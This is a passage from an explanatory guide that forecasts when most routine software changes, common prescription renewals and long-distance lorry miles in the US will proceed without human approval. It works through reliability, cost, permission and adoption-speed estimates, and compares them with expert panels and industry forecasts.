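2. Estimate when the system will be reliable enough. Its error rate must be below the break-even rate, and firms must have checked enough cases to know that.
3. Estimate when dropping approval will pay, after counting equipment, insurance and the cost of mistakes.
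4. Estimate when laws, insurers and the owners of the necessary accounts will permit it across enough of the field to make a majority possible.
5. Take the latest of these three dates as the start, because an organisation needs all three conditions.
6. Add the time the practice needs to spread from its first users to half of all decisions.
7. Allow for accidents, and for the chance that the share levels off below half.

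Each estimate needs a low, a middle and a high date. The forecaster might give the condition a 10% chance of being met by the low date, 50% by the middle one and 90% by the high one.

For the sixth step, the examples below assume that 5% of decisions are already made without human approval at the start date. On the adoption curve described earlier, the number of years it takes to go from 5% to 50% is 2.9 divided by the yearly growth rate of the odds. The rise takes about three years at a rate of 1, six years at 0.5 and 15 years at 0.2.

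The dates in the three examples are illustrative and refer to the end of the year. All three fields are in the United States.

### Routine software changes

The end point is when more than half of small changes to live software, such as bug fixes and updates, go ahead without a person approving them. Approving the agent's intermediate steps doesn't count as approving the change.

Coding agents are already widespread. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, use them. Dropping the final review needs no new equipment and saves engineers' time, so the cost condition is probably met now. Few laws prevent it, but some customers and auditors expect a second person to approve each change. The middle date for permission is therefore 2027.

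Reliability is the main obstacle. VentureBeat's August survey showed that automated tests still miss failures that customers then see. A middle date of 2028 gives firms two years to improve the tests. Spread could then take about four years, because vendors can change a default overnight but large organisations take longer to accept it.

### Renewal of common prescriptions

Here the end point is that software issues more than half of renewals for common chronic conditions without a clinician approving each one.

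Renewals follow fairly clear rules, so the software may be good enough soon, but proving it takes longer. Utah requires physicians to check 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if they find no errors, that shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checked renewals. A busy company could collect those within a year or two, which suggests a middle date of 2029 for reliability.

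Permission will probably take longer, because each state has its own licensing law. If states with 80% of the population allowed renewals without human approval, software would have to issue 63% of the renewals in those states to reach half of the national total. The example uses 2034 as the middle date for broad permission and 2045 as the high date, because a change that needs dozens of legislatures can stall for a long time.

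### Long-distance lorry driving

For lorries, the end point is when more than half of long-distance miles are driven with nobody in the cab. This is stricter than the definition of an autonomous system used so far, which would include a lorry that drives itself while a safety driver watches. The stricter test is used because a haulage company saves the driver's wages only if it doesn't need a driver in the cab.

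*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the developer Aurora had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June. That is about 0.2% of the 250 million miles without a death in the earlier calculation for driverless cars. A thousand lorries, each driving 200,000 miles a year, could cover 250 million miles in 15 months, so good evidence on safety depends on a large fleet.

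According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), Aurora's rival Kodiak says it will launch by the end of 2026 and has completed 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that its lorries are safe. The 93% measures progress on that argument, not how safe the lorries are.

Permission varies by state. In August, California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test autonomous lorries, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A national majority would be difficult to reach without the big states on the main freight routes, so the high date for permission is 2038.

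The middle result depends on cost and on the supply of lorries. Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile for its driving system if the customer owns the lorry, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). If a human driver costs $1 a mile, the customer saves less than 15 cents a mile, or less than $30,000 a year on a lorry that covers 200,000 miles. Some of that saving has to pay for extra equipment. Aurora expects its new hardware to cost less than half as much as the old. But it lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, so nobody yet knows whether it can make a profit at these prices.

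Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, wants to be building 1,000 lorries a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). If American long-distance haulage needs a million ordinary lorries, and a driverless lorry covers twice the miles because it has no driver who must rest, then 25,000 driverless lorries would cover 5% of the miles and 250,000 would cover half. If factories build 1,000 in 2027 and double their output every year, the total passes 25,000 in 2031. If output grows by 50% a year, the total passes 25,000 in 2033, and at 25% a year, in 2035. Other manufacturers could bring these dates forward.

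### The three results

Each cell gives the low, middle and high estimate.

| | Software changes | Prescription renewals | Long-distance lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable enough | 2026 / 2028 / 2032 | 2027 / 2029 / 2032 | 2027 / 2030 / 2034 |
| Cheap enough | 2026 / 2026 / 2028 | 2026 / 2027 / 2029 | 2031 / 2033 / 2035 |
| Permitted | 2026 / 2027 / 2029 | 2029 / 2034 / 2045 | 2027 / 2030 / 2038 |
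| Start (latest of the three) | 2026 / 2028 / 2032 | 2029 / 2034 / 2045 | 2031 / 2033 / 2038 |
| Years to spread | 3 / 4 / 10 | 4 / 7 / 15 | 6 / 10 / 15 |
| Majority | 2029 / 2032 / 2042 | 2033 / 2041 / 2060 | 2037 / 2043 / 2053 |
| What sets the middle start date | Reliability | Permission | Supply of lorries |

Only software has a middle date within "years", meaning by the end of 2036. The middle dates for the other two fall between "years" and "decades", although a slow change in state laws could push renewals well past 2046. For lorries, supply sets the low and middle dates but permission sets the high one, so a forecaster should look at more than the middle column.

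If AI systems became reliable two years sooner in all three fields, the middle date for software would move only one year, from 2032 to 2031, because the start would then depend on when permission was given. The dates for renewals and lorries would not move unless better systems also persuaded state legislators or helped factories build lorries faster.

These dates leave out the seventh step. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an accident that stops progress for two years. Over the ten years that lorries take to spread, such accidents would add about two years on average, moving the majority from 2043 to 2045. If there is also a 20% chance that most states never allow unapproved renewals, the chance of a majority by 2041 falls from about 50% to 40%.

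### Common mistakes

A reliable system gives insurers better figures and regulators more confidence, so meeting the reliability condition makes the cost and permission conditions more likely to be met too. Forecasters often multiply the chances of the conditions as if they were independent. If each of the three has a 60% chance of being met by 2030, that method gives a 22% chance of meeting them all. But if meeting the reliability condition raises the chance for cost to 80%, and meeting both raises the chance for permission to 75%, the chance of meeting all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 36%.

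Taking the latest middle date has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the chance that one of the other conditions will be met even later. This probably makes the software forecast a little early, since its middle dates for reliability and permission are only a year apart.

An average over the whole economy may not describe any single field. The average of the three middle dates is about 2039. By then, most routine software changes would have been shipping without human approval for seven years, while doctors and drivers would still be doing most of the work in the other two fields.

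Pilots are easy to mistake for adoption because they make news. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN. On the assumptions above, those lorries would cover 0.04% of long-distance miles.

Comparing surveys that count different things can produce a false growth rate. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in countries with official statistics used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Another survey put the share of organisations using AI at 88%, up from 78%. A forecaster who compared the 14.2% from the first series with the 88% from the second would see a sixfold rise in a year. Neither series measures whether the AI acts without approval.

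Smooth curves also hide reversals. When growth is exponential, even a pause has a large effect, as a forecast for driverless taxis shows.

### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks LEAP, a panel of AI experts, economists and others, for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results, from 339 experts. The institute asked them "What percentage of U.S. ride-hailing trips will be provided by autonomous vehicles" at SAE Level 4 or above in 2027 and 2030. The median expert answered 20% for 2030.

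The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his lower numbers. He first checked the definitions, including whether SAE might change what Level 4 means before 2030. He then took the panel's baseline of 0.27% in late 2024 and roughly doubled it every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thinks he gave more weight to regulation and physical limits than the experts did. One year without growth would cut his 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

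Waymo's record can support a high or a low forecast, depending on the period used to estimate growth. Its rides doubled in about 11 months up to March 2026. If the odds that a trip is driverless grew at that pace from late 2024 to late 2030, driverless cars would provide about 20% of trips, the same as the experts' median forecast. If growth slowed to 50% a year from late 2026, the rate Hubbard found in California, the share would be about 6%. Goldman Sachs forecasts that driverless cars will have roughly 8% of the US rideshare market in 2030.

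Goldman Sachs also expects about 25,000 autonomous lorries in 2030, a year earlier than the fastest path in the example above. Others are more cautious about vehicles. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found that the dates industry leaders expected had slipped by one to two years since the 2023 survey, so the remaining wait had hardly shortened.

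LEAP's experts have made the opposite mistake about what AI can do. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tests by the end of the year. One model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported. But LEAP will count the problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. The mathematics took far less time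 than most of the panel expected, but official recognition will take as long as usual. A forecaster who adjusts for this record should therefore move the date for reliability earlier without changing the date for permission.

Forecasts about work in general are harder to compare with the three examples. The median LEAP expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A small play-money market on the same question, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, had its midpoint between 20% and 25%. Both count hours when a person works with AI, so someone may still approve everything it does. The research firm Gartner forecasts something closer to work done without a human in the loop. It predicts that AI will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, but that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent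 projects by the end of 2027, as *Detecting Shadow AI* reports. The 15% forecast is hard to test unless someone specifies which decisions count.

### Scenarios with an automation share

Economists use an "automation share" to separate work that AI does on its own from work that a person does with its help. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of those tasks that people use it for. The last column below is that product multiplied by the automation share. The bottom row uses median answers from their August survey of 10,980 American adults.

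| 2030 | Tasks AI affects | Use on those tasks | Automation share | Work AI does outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Substantial change | 30% | 40% | 75% | 9% |
| Extreme change | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| US adults | 44% | 40% | 47% | 8% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the results show what follows from the assumptions and aren't predictions. The last column can't be read as the share of work done without human approval, because if AI writes a whole contract and a lawyer approves it, the model can count the writing as automated.

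The scenarios are still a useful check on the time to spread. They start with AI used on 10% of the affected tasks in mid-2026 and reach 20%, 40% or 60% by the start of 2030. The odds of use therefore grow at about 0.23, 0.51 or 0.74 a year. The middle software forecast uses 0.7, close to the extreme scenario. That is reasonable for a field that adopts tools unusually fast, but it would be rash for most others.

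Even with extreme change, AI would do only 27% of all work outright in 2030. AI can therefore make most decisions in one field without human approval long before anything similar happens across the economy.

### What should change the forecast

The table shows how far some possible events would move the middle dates. The effects of insurers' terms and of a public failure are rough judgements, and the others follow from the worked examples.

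| Observation | Effect on the middle date |
|---|---|
| A new vendor default lets changes go live without approval, and the unapproved share jumps from 5% to 20% | Software about two years earlier |
| Malpractice insurers charge no more for unapproved renewals | Renewals one to two years earlier |
| Most malpractice insurers refuse to cover unapproved renewals | Renewals about three years later |
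| A federal law permits unapproved renewals in every state from 2028 | Renewals five years earlier, in 2036 |
| Unapproved irreversible changes rise from 5% to 10% of all irreversible changes in a year | Software unchanged, because this matches the assumed speed |
| The same share rises only from 5% to 6% | Software up to 11 years later |
| A fatal crash takes driverless lorries off the road nationwide for two years | Lorries two to four years later |

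The figures on irreversible changes are especially useful, because organisations that stop requiring approval even for those changes probably trust the system. A single year's change could be noise, so the forecaster should wait for a second survey with the same questions before moving a forecast date by a decade.

Several of these events can have one cause. If a crash leads insurers to withdraw cover and a state to suspend permits, the forecaster should estimate one total delay instead of adding three separate delays.

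News also matters less when it concerns a condition that doesn't set the date. If the Teamsters win their case and California bars driverless lorries until 2032, the middle forecast for lorries stays at 2043, because the factories would not have built enough of them before 2033 anyway. If the ban lasts until 2036 and a national majority is impossible without California, both the start and the majority come three years later.
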